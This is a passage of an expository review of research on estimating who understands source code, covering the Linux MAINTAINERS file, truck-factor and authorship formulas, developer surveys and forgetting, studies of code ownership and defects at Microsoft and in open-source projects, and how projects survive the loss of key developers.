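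Even so, some of the gaps were real. Programs use the `/proc` file system to get information about everything running on the computer. It had received 171 commits in a year, and Corbet wrote that everybody depended on it but nobody had taken responsibility for it.

Just over 2,800 files matched no entry in the MAINTAINERS file. Most were header files, which hold definitions that other files share, and their maintainers had probably forgotten to list them. Another 72 were in the directory for the kernel's central functions, and Corbet was sure that their lack of an entry "does not reflect reality". These counts must leave out the last entry, "THE REST", because it matches every file. That entry gives its status as "Buried alive in reporters" and names Torvalds as maintainer.

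An entry can also cover a file that its maintainers rarely work on. Ted Ts'o, a file system developer, gave two examples when Duda asked about missing status lines. Both files control when the kernel writes changed data from memory to disk. One is in the file system directory and the other is in the memory management directory, but Ts'o said that the main maintainers of those areas rarely touched them and that a smaller group of file system maintainers did the work. Corbet's script wouldn't catch this, because it counts a maintainer who is active anywhere in an entry as active in all of it.

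### Reconstructing subsystems from overlapping entries

Ts'o also told Duda that kernel developers define terms such as "subsystem" for their own convenience, not so that academics can study them "like insects under glass". *Finding real-world kernel subsystems* (Corbet, 2021) describes an attempt by Pia Eichinger and her colleagues to identify the subsystems. They were interested in safety-critical equipment, which is easier to certify if its makers can show that developers follow a defined process. For the kernel, that means checking whether each patch went through the right maintainer, which requires knowing which entries belong together.

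The MAINTAINERS file doesn't make this clear. More than 100 entries had "media" in their names, for instance, but none was called the media subsystem. Eichinger drew a graph with a point for each entry and a line between any two that covered some of the same code. The full graph was too tangled to read, so she kept only the largest 20 per cent of the entries and looked for clusters. In the media cluster, many driver entries were connected to one called "media input infrastructure", which she concluded was the real media subsystem.

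She found twelve clusters at the top level:

- Arm processors, and a separate cluster for Arm code that included the OMAP chips
- drivers in general, USB, SCSI (mostly used for storage) and InfiniBand (a fast network for data centres)
- graphics, media and sound
- networking, cryptography and documentation.

Graphics, unlike media, consisted of many small clusters that overlapped heavily, with no single entry tying them together. Eichinger said it did not conform to the hierarchical model. Corbet thought this probably reflected group maintainership. One reader suggested also grouping entries that name the same git repository, which would put most of the connected graphics entries together.

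The list leaves out memory management, file systems and every type of processor except Arm, even though these are important parts of the kernel. The method finds only places where large entries overlap. If two groups of developers work together every day but list separate files, the graph has no line between them. The graph is a reasonable starting point for checking the route a patch took, but it can't show who understands the code.

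### What seven programmers said they knew

Researchers usually measure developers' knowledge of code by asking them to rate it themselves. Avelino's truck factor method takes the weights in its degree of authorship (DOA) formula from one such study, *Degree-of-Knowledge* (Fritz, Ou and Murphy, 2009).

Fritz and colleagues studied seven professional Java programmers on one team. For each programmer, the researchers randomly picked 40 classes, methods or fields that the programmer had recently looked at, edited or written. Many of these were much smaller than a file. The programmers rated their knowledge of each one from 1 to 5. A 5 meant they could reproduce the code without looking at it, a 3 that they would have to investigate first, and a 1 that they knew nothing about it.

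This produced 246 usable ratings. The researchers used a regression to predict the ratings from four things: whether the programmer had created the code, how often they had changed it since, how often others had changed it, and how much the programmer had recently viewed or edited it in their programming software. Creating the code had the largest effect, raising the predicted rating by about 1.1 points.

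Together, the four factors explained 25 per cent of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.25). The other 75 per cent came from things the researchers hadn't measured, or from differences in how people rate themselves. When they used the same weights to predict 80 ratings by two programmers elsewhere, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.38.

That is a respectable result for a small exploratory study, but truck factor researchers have applied the formula well beyond the conditions the study covered. They kept the weights for creating and changing code and dropped the fourth factor, because few projects record what developers look at. The weights were based on three months of changes to small pieces of Java, but the researchers applied them to entire files with many years of history, in many programming languages. The formula also predicts a rating out of 5, but Ana's score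 in the earlier example was 5.21.

Fritz and colleagues also tested whether their full measure, including viewing and editing, could identify the expert on a larger part of the program. For each of 78 groups of classes, it picked one person. Six of the programmers then said who they thought knew each group best. They named one person in 301 cases, and the measure's choice matched theirs in 166 of these, or 55 per cent. The programmers admitted that some of their answers were guesses, and all six thought the resulting map of who knew what was reasonable.

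The measure did better than counting commits. The two methods disagreed about 21 groups of classes, for which the programmers had given 69 answers. The full measure matched 34 of these answers and the commit count matched 17.

### A larger survey

In *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022), Cury, Avelino and colleagues asked the same kind of question on a much larger scale. They e-mailed 7,803 developers from 111 popular open-source projects, and the 501 replies gave them 1,024 ratings of individual files. They also received 163 ratings from 38 developers on two projects at Ericsson, the telecoms company.

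They compared the ratings with twelve measures from the commit history. The table gives some of the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure put the answers in the same order as the developers' ratings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with self-rated knowledge |
|---|---|
| Created the file | 0.33 |
| Lines added | 0.31 |
| Lines still in the file | 0.29 |
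| Number of commits | 0.20 |
| Lines deleted | 0.02 |
| Size of the file | −0.21 |
| Number of other developers who have changed it since | −0.21 |
| Days since the developer's last commit | −0.24 |

All of these measures are weak guides to who understands the code. Researchers have most often used the number of commits, but it did worse than several others. Having created the file was the best single guide, which gives some support to the kernel's custom of asking authors to become maintainers.

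Cury and colleagues then tried to separate the experts, defined as developers who had rated themselves 4 or 5, from everyone else. They compared several methods by F-measure, which combines precision and recall in one figure. One method, a random forest, combines many decision trees and used four of the measures: lines added, whether the developer had created the file, the file's size and the days since the developer's last commit. The bottom row of the table shows the score for calling every developer an expert, calculated from the proportion of experts in each sample.

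| Method | Precision, open source | Recall, open source | F-measure, open source | F-measure, Ericsson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOA | 55% | 97% | 70% | 68% |
| Number of commits | 60% | 87% | 70% | 67% |
| Share of current lines | 56% | 83% | 67% | 55% |
| Random forest | 73% | 74% | 73% | 60% |
| Calling everybody an expert | 54% | 100% | 70% | 64% |

On the open-source projects, DOA was barely better than calling everybody an expert. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F-measure, which for DOA meant accepting anyone with at least 10 per cent of the file's highest score. Avelino's truck factor method uses a much stricter cut-off of 75 per cent, so it will exclude more people, including some who know the file.

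The figures imply that the random forest classified about 71 per cent of the open-source cases correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for DOA. At Ericsson, its F-measure was lower than DOA's, perhaps because it had only 163 ratings to learn from.

People were asked only about files they had changed, so DOA's recall of 97 per cent means that it found nearly all the experts among a file's committers. Someone who had learned a file only by reviewing or using it couldn't appear in the results.

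The ratings also measure understanding imperfectly. Like Fritz and colleagues, Cury and colleagues described the middle of the scale in terms of reproducing the code, which depends mostly on memory. A maintainer may know exactly which changes would break a file without being able to write it out again, and an overconfident author may give themselves a 5. Neither group checked the ratings by, say, showing developers a proposed change and asking what it would break.

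### How quickly developers forget

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in 1885 showing that people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly, a pattern now known as the forgetting curve. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues investigated whether it also applies to code, using a survey of developers and the history of ten open-source projects. They considered how often a developer had edited a file, how much of its current code the developer had written, and whether the developer kept track of other people's changes.

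*Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) concluded that the forgetting curve applies to software and found a comparatively strong relationship between repeated edits and familiarity. Cury and colleagues found a weaker one, with a correlation of 0.20 between number of commits and familiarity.

A simple commit count may hide the effect of returning to code over time. Someone who commits to a file ten times in one week and then moves on has the same total as someone who commits to it once a month for ten months, but the second person probably remembers it better. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* proposes testing this kind of difference with a controlled experiment in which two groups would see the same code at different intervals.

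Developers themselves agree that they forget, but not on how fast. Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, surveyed 269 software engineers, of whom 76 per cent thought that knowledge of code decays. The median estimate was that half of it is gone after four months, with little agreement around that figure. In their own measure, Jabrayilzade and colleagues assumed that the knowledge left from a contribution after *t* days is:

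knowledge left = e^(−t/220)

If a developer's knowledge of code halves every 220 × ln 2 days, or about five months, someone who wrote a driver and hasn't touched it for two years has less than 4 per cent of their original knowledge left. That seems too low for someone who designed the driver, and possibly too high for someone who copied a few lines into it.

### A replacement for degree of authorship

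Cury and his colleagues turned the four measures from their random forest into the formula for degree of expertise (DOE). Cury and Avelino (2024), in *Knowledge Islands*, give it as:

DOE = 5.282 + 0.232 ln(1 + lines added) + 0.362 FA − 0.194 ln(1 + days) − 0.288 ln(size)

FA means the same as in DOA, "days" is the time since the developer's last commit to the file, and "size" is the file's current line count. Unlike a DOA score, a DOE score falls over time even if nobody else changes the file.

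Suppose Ana created a 500-line file three years ago and hasn't touched it since. Ben has added 100 lines in three commits, the last ten days ago.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.282 | 5.282 |
| Lines added | 0.232 × ln 501 = 1.441 | 0.232 × ln 101 = 1.069 |
| Creating the file | 0.362 | 0 |
| Days since last commit | −0.194 × ln 1,096 = −1.359 | −0.194 × ln 11 = −0.466 |
| Size of the file | −0.288 × ln 600 = −1.840 | −0.288 × ln 600 = −1.840 |
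| Score | 3.89 | 4.05 |

Ben ranks higher, although Ana wrote five times as much. Under DOA, Ana would still lead by about 3.9 to 3.8. File size lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

DOE is more sensible than DOA on this point, but the gain in accuracy is modest. In *Source code expert identification* (2024), Cury, Avelino and colleagues put their new models into Avelino's truck factor algorithm. The best version identified projects' key developers with an average F-measure of 74 per cent, and found some people DOA had missed. Developers on an industrial project also thought the new estimate of its truck factor was more accurate. But the old and new models had similar F-measures for identifying the experts on individual files.

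The logarithms also make DOE rather insensitive to how much somebody has written. In Cury and Avelino's simulation of copying from ChatGPT, the score for an affected file fell by an average of only 0.126, about as much as if the last commit had been 20 days ago instead of ten. The score would therefore have fallen only slightly even if developers had understood none of the copied lines.

### Learning code without changing it

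DOE and DOA both leave out anything a developer learns by reading. Fritz and colleagues found that, on an average day, each programmer at their main site had been paying significant attention to 43 pieces of code but had written or changed only 11 of them in the previous three months. At the second site, each had written or changed about four out of 60.

They also asked three programmers which code a newcomer should study, and showed each one the 20 pieces on which that programmer had scored highest. The programmers thought only two of the 60 pieces would be useful. They would rather have recommended the interfaces that the rest of the code relied on, which had scores at or near zero because the people who wrote them had seldom needed to look at them again. Parnas thought programmers most needed to know these interfaces, but their low scores implied that hardly anybody knew them.

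Code review is the easiest kind of reading to trace. In *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (2013), Peter Rigby and Christian Bird compared review at software companies and in open-source projects. They found that developers who took part in reviews knew about 66 to 150 per cent more files than they had changed, depending on the project. This supports Vetter's argument that review spreads knowledge, but "knew about" is a low standard, because it can include a reviewer who glanced at one line of a file and learned almost nothing else about it.

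Jabrayilzade and colleagues asked engineers to rank the ways people contribute to and share knowledge of a project. A method scored 1 each time an engineer ranked it first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Source of knowledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Commits | 0.560 |
| Code reviews | 0.403 |
| Bug reports and other issues | 0.316 |
| Test cases | 0.296 |
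| Project documentation | 0.268 |
| Comments in the code | 0.222 |
| Online meetings | 0.214 |
| Meetings in person | 0.203 |
| Open chat channels | 0.149 |

Engineers ranked commits first, so it is reasonable for researchers to study them. But the engineers evidently thought a good deal of knowledge also passes through other channels. Jabrayilzade and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer who writes hardly any code but takes part in reviews and discussions.

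The researchers therefore built a version of Avelino's truck factor method that also counted reviews and meetings. A review counted half as much as a commit. They assumed that anyone who met a commit's author within a week of the commit had learned something about the code, counting up to four hours of meeting time.

They tested this method on 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming software. Its estimates differed from the developers' own by an average of 5.46 people, compared with 5.80 for Avelino's method. The improvement is small, and either error is very large for a project with a truck factor of 2. Developers on eight projects also named the key people. In seven of these projects, the two methods produced identical lists, mainly because there was little review data. The lists included only 39 per cent of the people the developers had named.

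This was a weak test of whether reviews and meetings matter, because only 14 people took part, the projects had recorded few reviews, and the researchers had to guess which meetings were about which code. Still, the result suggests that adding more kinds of activity to the formula won't quickly solve the problem.

The engineers also disagreed with Avelino's 50 per cent limit. Most respondents thought a project would be in trouble before 20 per cent of its files had lost all their authors. A lower limit would usually give a lower truck factor, however authorship is defined.

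### What commit data can safely support

A developer with a bug in an unfamiliar driver can safely use the commit history to decide whom to ask. The history will include nearly everyone who has learned the driver by working on it, and e-mailing someone who turns out to have forgotten it takes little time. The person who created the file or recently added many lines is a sensible first choice. Anyone else who recently gave a "Reviewed-by" tag is also worth asking, since they have at least claimed to have read the code carefully.

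Ownership records are less useful to a manager who needs the name of one expert. Even the random forest was wrong about more than a quarter of the people it classified as experts, although they had all changed the file. The manager should ask the person whether they know the code before relying on the result.

It's even riskier to treat a missing name as evidence that nobody understands a file. Commit data leave out people who learned the code by reviewing, testing or using it, and Corbet's search shows how easily a second email address can hide someone who did commit.

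Truck factor estimates combine all these errors. Counting authors who have forgotten their code makes the estimate too high, leaving out knowledgeable reviewers makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger in a given project. The estimate can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum for the number of people a project could lose. A fall from one year to the next is more informative than a single estimate if the method stays the same, because some of the errors will too. But if the team started reviewing more carefully between the two estimates, knowledge may have spread even though the number fell.

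## Whether concentrated ownership leads to fewer defects

Commit counts can help predict which code is likely to fail even when they are a poor measure of what any one developer knows. Someone who makes most of the changes to a component probably knows it better than a colleague who edits it once a year, and may feel more responsible for testing it. But if that person leaves, nobody else will have much experience with the code. Spreading the work around would reduce that risk but might lead to more defects.

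### Minor contributors in Windows

Christian Bird and colleagues made the best-known case for concentrated ownership in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). They studied the binaries of Windows Vista and Windows 7, and calculated each developer's share of the changes to each binary since the previous version of Windows:

ownership share = one developer's changes ÷ everybody's changes

They then gave each binary four scores:

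- Ownership is the largest share that any one developer has.
- Minor is the number of developers with a share of 5 per cent or less.
- Major is the number of developers with more than 5 per cent.
- Total is the number of developers altogether.

Here is an invented component with 200 commits, each of which changes one file.

| Developer | Commits | Share | Type of contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 118 | 59% | Major |
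| Ben | 46 | 23% | Major |
| Carla | 16 | 8% | Major |
| Dan | 8 | 4% | Minor |
| Elif | 6 | 3% | Minor |
| Farid | 4 | 2% | Minor |
| Grace | 2 | 1% | Minor |

The component has 59 per cent ownership and seven contributors, three major and four minor. If an eighth person corrects one spelling mistake, ownership stays at about 59 per cent (118 ÷ 201), but the number of minor contributors rises from four to five. If the threshold were 10 per cent instead of 5, Carla would also be a minor contributor. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code ownership in open-source software*, note that Bird and colleagues chose 5 per cent arbitrarily, but got similar results with thresholds between 2 and 10 per cent.

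Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures both before and after release. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), this correlation was stronger than those with size, complexity or churn (the amount of code changed). Binaries in which one person made a larger share of the changes had fewer failures, but *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) reports that this relationship was weaker.

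Large binaries have more places for faults and also need more people, so Bird and colleagues had to separate the effect of ownership from that of size. They first modelled the number of failures with a regression on ordinary measures such as size and churn, then added the ownership measures. Adding them explained more of the variation in failures, so the number of contributors wasn't just a proxy for size.

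Foucault and colleagues point out that most major contributors to one binary were minor contributors to another, so the minor contributors weren't necessarily beginners. If unfamiliarity caused the failures, it was unfamiliarity with the particular binary, and general experience of Windows hadn't made up for it. Bird and colleagues' results suggested that developers should ask a component's owner to make a change instead of making it themselves.

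An earlier report, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), covered Windows Vista and two open-source programs, the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming environment. Ownership was related to faults in all three, though more strongly in some than in others.

### Weaker results in seven Java projects

Foucault and colleagues tried to generalise this "ownership law" to open-source software and mostly failed. They used seven Java projects for which other researchers had published counts of bugs found after release. Java has no equivalent of a Windows binary, so they calculated the measures for single files and for packages, which are groups of related files. They did this both over the project's whole history and over the time since its previous release.

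Results were clearer for packages than for files, and for the shorter period than for the longer one. The table shows correlations with the number of bugs for packages over the shorter period. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant, and a dash means the project had no minor contributors.

| Project | Minor contributors | All contributors | Size | Minor contributors, allowing for size | All contributors, allowing for size |
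|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | – | 0.41 |
| JDT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.18* | 0.26* |
| PDE | – | 0.49 | 0.61 | – | 0.38 |
| Ant | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Camel | 0.10* | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04* | 0.19 |
| Log4J | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.38* | 0.30* |
| Lucene | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

In every project except Ant, a package's size predicted its bugs better than the number of people who had worked on it. Foucault and colleagues concluded that ownership had no relationship with bugs once they controlled for size. That slightly overstates the result, because some weak to moderate correlations remained, and several projects had too few packages to give a clear answer. But the correlations were much weaker than those found in Windows.

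Two of the projects had no minor contributors since the previous release. This is partly because nobody can have 5 per cent or less of the changes to a file until it has had at least 20 changes, and most files don't get that many between releases. Counting minor contributors worked well for heavily edited Windows binaries, but there were few to count in these projects.

In Equinox, packages with a higher top-developer share had more bugs (a correlation of 0.60), the opposite of the Windows result. This is probably because packages nobody had changed since the last release were given a share of zero, while most of the others had one dominant author, so the share mainly showed whether a package had changed.

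Foucault and colleagues attributed the results to "heroes", the few developers who do most of the work in many open-source projects while others fix one bug and leave. If nearly every package has a hero, ownership varies too little to explain why some packages have more bugs than others. But the correlations were no stronger in the projects that shared work more evenly, so their data give this explanation little support.

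Some of the same researchers returned to the question in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015). This time they found a relationship between ownership and quality, but said its added value over other measures was "still to be proven".

### Files and directories at Microsoft

Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, studied Microsoft's code again, this time looking at files and directories instead of whole binaries in Windows, Office, Office 365 and Exchange, a mail server. They thought Bird and colleagues' result was convincing but hard for a team to act on, because splitting up a binary just to give it a clear owner would damage the design.

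The researchers counted anyone who made less than half of a file's changes as a minor contributor, because files have far fewer contributors than binaries. For almost three quarters of the files in Office, nearly all the changes to each file came from one person. The researchers measured quality by the number of bugs that developers fixed during the release cycle.

| Release | Files: correlation of bugs with number of minor contributors | Directories: correlation of bugs with proportion of minor contributors | Directories: precision | Directories: recall |
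|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 15 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 75% | 53% |
| Office 16 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 77% | 56% |
| Exchange 2013 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 75% | 61% |
| Exchange 2015 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 78% | 60% |
| Office 365 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 85% | 71% |
| Windows | 0.34 | 0.55 | 75% | 59% |

The last two columns show how well a model using only ownership measures identified directories with at least one bug. About three quarters of the directories it picked had a bug (precision), and it found around 60 per cent of all the directories with bugs (recall). For individual files with at least two changes, median precision was about the same, but median recall fell to 38 per cent. Many bugs therefore occur in code that has a strong owner.

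To check whether ownership was just a proxy for how often people edited the code, Greiler and colleagues built another model from the number of edits alone. It performed far worse, but its precision was exactly 19 per cent for both files and directories in all six releases, which looks more like a fault in the model than a real result. They adjusted the directory measures for size but not the file measures, so file size could explain some of the file-level correlations.

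### Why the three studies disagree

The three groups used similar names for rather different measurements.

| | Bird and colleagues | Foucault and colleagues, 2014 | Greiler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Two versions of Windows | Seven open-source Java projects | Four Microsoft products |
| Unit | Binary | Package or file | Directory or file |
| Minor contributor | 5% of changes or less | 5% of changes or less | Less than 50% of changes |
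| Defects | Before and after release | After release | Fixed during the release cycle |
| Relationship with ownership | Strong | Weak or absent | Moderate |

Measuring ownership by binary instead of by file can reverse a component's score. Suppose 25 developers each write one file and make eight commits to it, and nobody else changes it. Each file then has one owner, who made 100 per cent of its changes. But if the 25 files compile into one binary, each developer made 4 per cent of its changes, so the binary has 25 minor contributors and no major ones. A manager who saw only the binary's score would think the code had no clear owners.

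Bird and colleagues' finding about binaries doesn't establish that a file is safer with one author. It could mean that a binary is more likely to fail when many people write it and each knows only their own part, which is closer to the argument about coordination. Greiler and colleagues tested the claim about files more directly and found a weaker relationship.

The bug records also differed in quality. Microsoft keeps good internal records of which bug belongs to which code. The bug counts for the Java projects came from searching commit messages for bug numbers, which misses any fix whose author didn't mention the number. Missing bugs would tend to weaken a real correlation between ownership and defects, though they would also weaken the correlation between code size and defects.

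The difference between companies and open-source projects may therefore matter less than it seems. The seven Java projects differed from Windows in their workforce, but also in programming language, component size and number of changes, so a single comparison between them cannot show which of these differences explains the results.

### Whose lines developers repair

Counting the contributors to a file doesn't show who wrote the faulty part. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, instead traced who had written the lines that developers later changed to fix bugs. Faulty code was more strongly associated with a single developer, the opposite of what would be expected if the bugs came from too many people editing the same code.

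Rahman and Devanbu found that a developer's experience with the file being changed mattered more than their general experience. They suggested that projects pay most attention to changes made by a single developer who had done little work on that file.

This is compatible with the Windows result. A binary with 30 minor contributors may contain 30 pieces of code by developers who didn't know the surrounding code well. It would then have many contributors and many bugs, even if each bug were one person's mistake. On this account, making one developer the owner helps only if the owner checks the unfamiliar developers' changes or writes them instead.

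### Counting reviewers as owners

All the measures so far treat a person who reviews every patch to a component, but writes none, the same as someone who has never seen it. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) added reviewers to the calculation. The study covered two releases of Qt and four of OpenStack, an open-source system for running cloud computing services. Both projects recorded reviews in a tool that linked each one to a commit. The study included only modules (here, directories) in which every change had been reviewed.

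They divided the credit for reviewing each change equally among its reviewers:

review share = sum of (1 ÷ number of reviewers) over the changes a person reviewed ÷ all changes

In the earlier example, Dan wrote 4 per cent of the 200 changes. Suppose he also reviewed 60 of them, each time with one other person. His review share is 60 × 1/2 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. If the threshold for a major contributor is 5 per cent in both authoring and reviewing, he is a minor author but a major reviewer. Grace, who wrote 1 per cent and reviewed nothing, is minor in both.

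Depending on the release, between 13 and 58 per cent of minor authors were, like Dan, major reviewers. Between 67 and 86 per cent of the people who contributed to a module reviewed changes to it but wrote none. In Qt, about half of these reviewers were on the project's official list of core developers.

The researchers then compared modules that had at least one defect in the two months after release with modules that had none.

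| | Wrote 5% or less | Wrote more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed 5% or less | A larger proportion of developers in defective modules, in all six releases | Mixed results |
| Reviewed more than 5% | A larger proportion in clean modules, in all six releases | A larger proportion in clean modules, in five of six releases |

A module full of minor authors like Grace was more likely to be defective, while one full of minor authors like Dan was less likely to be, so the association with defects depended on whether the minor authors reviewed.

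Thongtanunam and colleagues then ran a regression that controlled for each module's size, its churn and how evenly its changes were spread over its files. The proportion of people who were minor in both activities was still significantly related to defects in five of the six releases. In four of them, the estimated probability of a defect rose quickly once such people made up more than half of a module's contributors.

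The top author's share of the changes predicted defects much less well. The researchers had to leave it out of the models for three releases because it overlapped too much with other measures, and it wasn't significant in any of the other three. This is evidence against the idea that concentration itself reduces defects. How many of the people involved were familiar with the module, through either writing or reviewing its code, mattered more.

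The total number of contributors also correlated with the proportion of unfamiliar ones, so the researchers dropped it too. The models therefore can't fully separate the effect of having many unfamiliar contributors from the effect of having many contributors. The researchers counted anybody who posted a comment as a reviewer, however superficial the comment. Giving more weight to people who commented more produced similar results, though a long discussion isn't always careful.

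Qt and OpenStack are open-source projects, so their results are some evidence that ownership also matters outside companies. Thongtanunam and colleagues' measures also suit the kernel better than the Windows measures do, because they count reviewing. Bird and colleagues would class a subsystem maintainer who reviews hundreds of patches and writes three as a minor contributor, whereas Thongtanunam and colleagues would class the same person as a major reviewer.

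### More recent attempts

In *Code Ownership*, Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024) measured ownership in 25 open-source releases by developers' share of a component's commits and by their share of its lines. The developers with the most commits often did not have the most lines, and commit share was more strongly associated with quality. Two researchers using different measures could therefore study the same project and disagree about who the owners are and how much ownership matters.

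*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) found less support for the original claim. It repeated earlier analyses on nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. It found no strong correlation between bugs and either the number of minor contributors or the total number of developers, but the number of major contributors correlated significantly with bugs.

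Brightsquid is much smaller than Microsoft. Only 52 developers had ever contributed to its projects, and its teams were fluid, so a minor contributor might attend the same meetings as the owner and know the code well. The result is a good reason not to apply the 5 per cent rule to a small company, but it is weak evidence about a project with thousands of contributors.

Koana and colleagues also reviewed 79 papers on ownership and found 28 definitions of it. Only three of the papers had both public code and public data, so when a replication fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause is different software or a different calculation.

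Recent summaries still disagree about the evidence. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* calls the correlation between ownership and faults unclear and mentions Brightsquid. *Who Finishes the Job?* treats the correlation as confirmed, but agrees with the 2015 follow-up that ownership adds little information beyond other measures. The second summary seems closer to the evidence from large projects, with the important exception of the review data from Qt and OpenStack.

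### Why many hands may be a symptom

Even a correlation in every project wouldn't prove that spreading work across more people causes defects, because difficult code may both fail more often and need more people. Here is an invented example with 200 components, half of them difficult.

| | Many minor contributors | Few minor contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult components | 40 of 80 fail (50%) | 10 of 20 fail (50%) |
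| Simple components | 2 of 20 fail (10%) | 8 of 80 fail (10%) |
| All components | 42 of 100 fail (42%) | 18 of 100 fail (18%) |

Overall, components with many minor contributors fail more than twice as often as those with few. But among equally difficult components, the number of contributors makes no difference, so keeping minor contributors out would prevent no failures. Researchers try to account for difficulty by controlling for size, churn and complexity, but these measure it only roughly. For example, a short piece of code that several processors run at once can be much harder to get right than a long list of settings.

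In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied security flaws in a version of the Linux kernel. Greiler and colleagues report that they found files that more than nine developers had changed were 16 times as likely as other files to contain a security flaw. This is a correlation, and those files may well have been more central to the kernel, more exposed to attackers and more closely studied by people looking for flaws. A driver with one author can have no known flaws because few people use the hardware and nobody has looked for any.

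Defects can also increase the number of contributors. When a component breaks, people from other teams may help to fix it, and each fix counts as a change. This especially affects failures before release, because they happen during the period in which researchers count changes. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out of their ownership measures for much the same reason and got very similar results when they included them, so this effect probably doesn't explain most of the correlation at Microsoft.

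They also asked engineers why some files had no main contributor. Interviews with six people from the Office team, and discussions with three engineers from other teams, produced several reasons:

- One person or team was handing the code over to another.
- Another team was reorganising the code without changing what it did.
- Several people had been fixing bugs.
- The file dealt with something that affected many parts of the program, or its design forced several teams to edit it.

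Each of these could cause defects even if the number of contributors does not. In the last case, other teams would still need to change the file if it had an official owner, and the engineers mostly thought fixing the design would be better.

Files without a main contributor had six times as many bugs on average, but the engineers weren't worried about all of them. The Office team deliberately discouraged strong ownership and made sure that an expert on the area approved each change. The engineers were concerned about files that they hadn't expected several groups to be editing. Greiler and colleagues thought some of these files had no real owner, but their commit counts can look the same as those of files that a team shares well.

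They advised against imposing strong ownership everywhere, because it keeps other people from learning the code. For a file with unclear responsibility, they recommended appointing someone to keep track of changes. Roughly like a kernel maintainer, this person would hear about changes, for example through review, while others could still make them.

The best test would be to appoint owners for a random sample of these files and compare the sample's later defects with those of the rest. None of these studies did that. The kernel's closest equivalent is Vetter's successful trial of shared commit rights in the Intel graphics driver. It changed who could accept patches more than who wrote them, and the developers already reviewed each other's work, so it can't settle the question for a project with weaker review.

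A project may not have to choose between having a knowledgeable owner and having enough people who know the code. If one developer writes nearly all of a driver and another carefully reviews every patch, the driver has a strong owner by Bird and colleagues' measures, and there is still somebody to ask if the author leaves. The results from Qt and OpenStack give no reason to expect more defects from this arrangement. But the reviewer has only practiced judging changes, and might still struggle to design the next one alone.

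## What happens when the people who know the code leave

A reviewer who has read every patch to a driver is the obvious person to take over when its author leaves. Some people think this kind of succession usually works because the code and its history are still there, and somebody who needs the program will learn it. Many developers told Avelino this in 2015 when they disputed their projects' truck factors. Others think departures do lasting harm because authors know reasons for the code that they never wrote down, and successors who don't know them will work more slowly and make mistakes.

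### Projects that lost all their key developers

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, counted how often popular GitHub projects lose all the developers they depend on, and how often they recover. They started with 3,000 repositories, 500 for each of six programming languages. They kept 1,932 after removing those with short or incomplete histories, and a few that weren't software or that their owners had labelled unmaintained.

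They ran their truck factor algorithm on each project once a year to list its key developers, then applied three definitions:

- A developer has left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent commit.
- A project has lost its key developers if everyone on the list has left.
- A project has survived if at least one new person later joins the list.

One of their examples is Satis, a tool for distributing PHP packages. In January 2016 it had two key developers, whom they call Alice and Bob. Alice had made her last commit in August 2015 and Bob in December, so the project lost both that month. By January 2017 a third developer, Charlotte, had done enough work to count as a key developer, so Satis survived.

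Of the 1,932 projects, 315 (16 per cent) lost all their key developers at least once, and 128 of those (41 per cent) survived. Of the recoveries, 64 per cent happened in the first year and another 23 per cent in the second. In 52 per cent of the surviving projects, the new key developers had all contributed before the loss. In 41 per cent they were all newcomers, and the rest had some of each. But 86 per cent of the survivors gained only one new key developer, so losing that person would leave them with none again.

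A higher truck factor gave only modest protection. Projects with a truck factor of 1 made up 57 per cent of the sample and 66 per cent of the losses. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had a truck factor of 6 and more than 2,000 files. Its six key developers all joined in its first year, 2011, and had all left by June 2015. The truck factor treats departures as independent, but people who start a project together may well lose interest or funding together.

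### How to read the survival rate

The survival rate of 41 per cent could be too high or too low. Under the first definition, a developer counts as having left only after somebody else has kept the project going for another year. If a sole author stops and nobody ever commits again, the most recent commit is the author's own, so the project doesn't count as having lost anyone. The rate therefore excludes the worst failures, as well as projects that their owners had labelled unmaintained, which makes recovery look more common than it is.

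Some of the projects that didn't survive may have been finished, or their users may have moved to something better. Jabrayilzade and colleagues raise this objection, noting that nobody knows whether the losses were undesirable. Avelino and colleagues had checked for finished projects by reading the introductory files of all 187 that didn't survive. They found only one whose developers described it as complete, and even that one still received bug fixes. This evidence is limited because developers who have lost interest in a project seldom return to update its introduction.

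Some developers who seem to have left are only on a long break. Among the key developers, 18 per cent had returned after more than a year without a commit. *Myth* (2024), whose full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue, cites an earlier study of 18 projects. In that study, every core developer took at least one break, 45 per cent stopped contributing for at least a year, and those who abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning.

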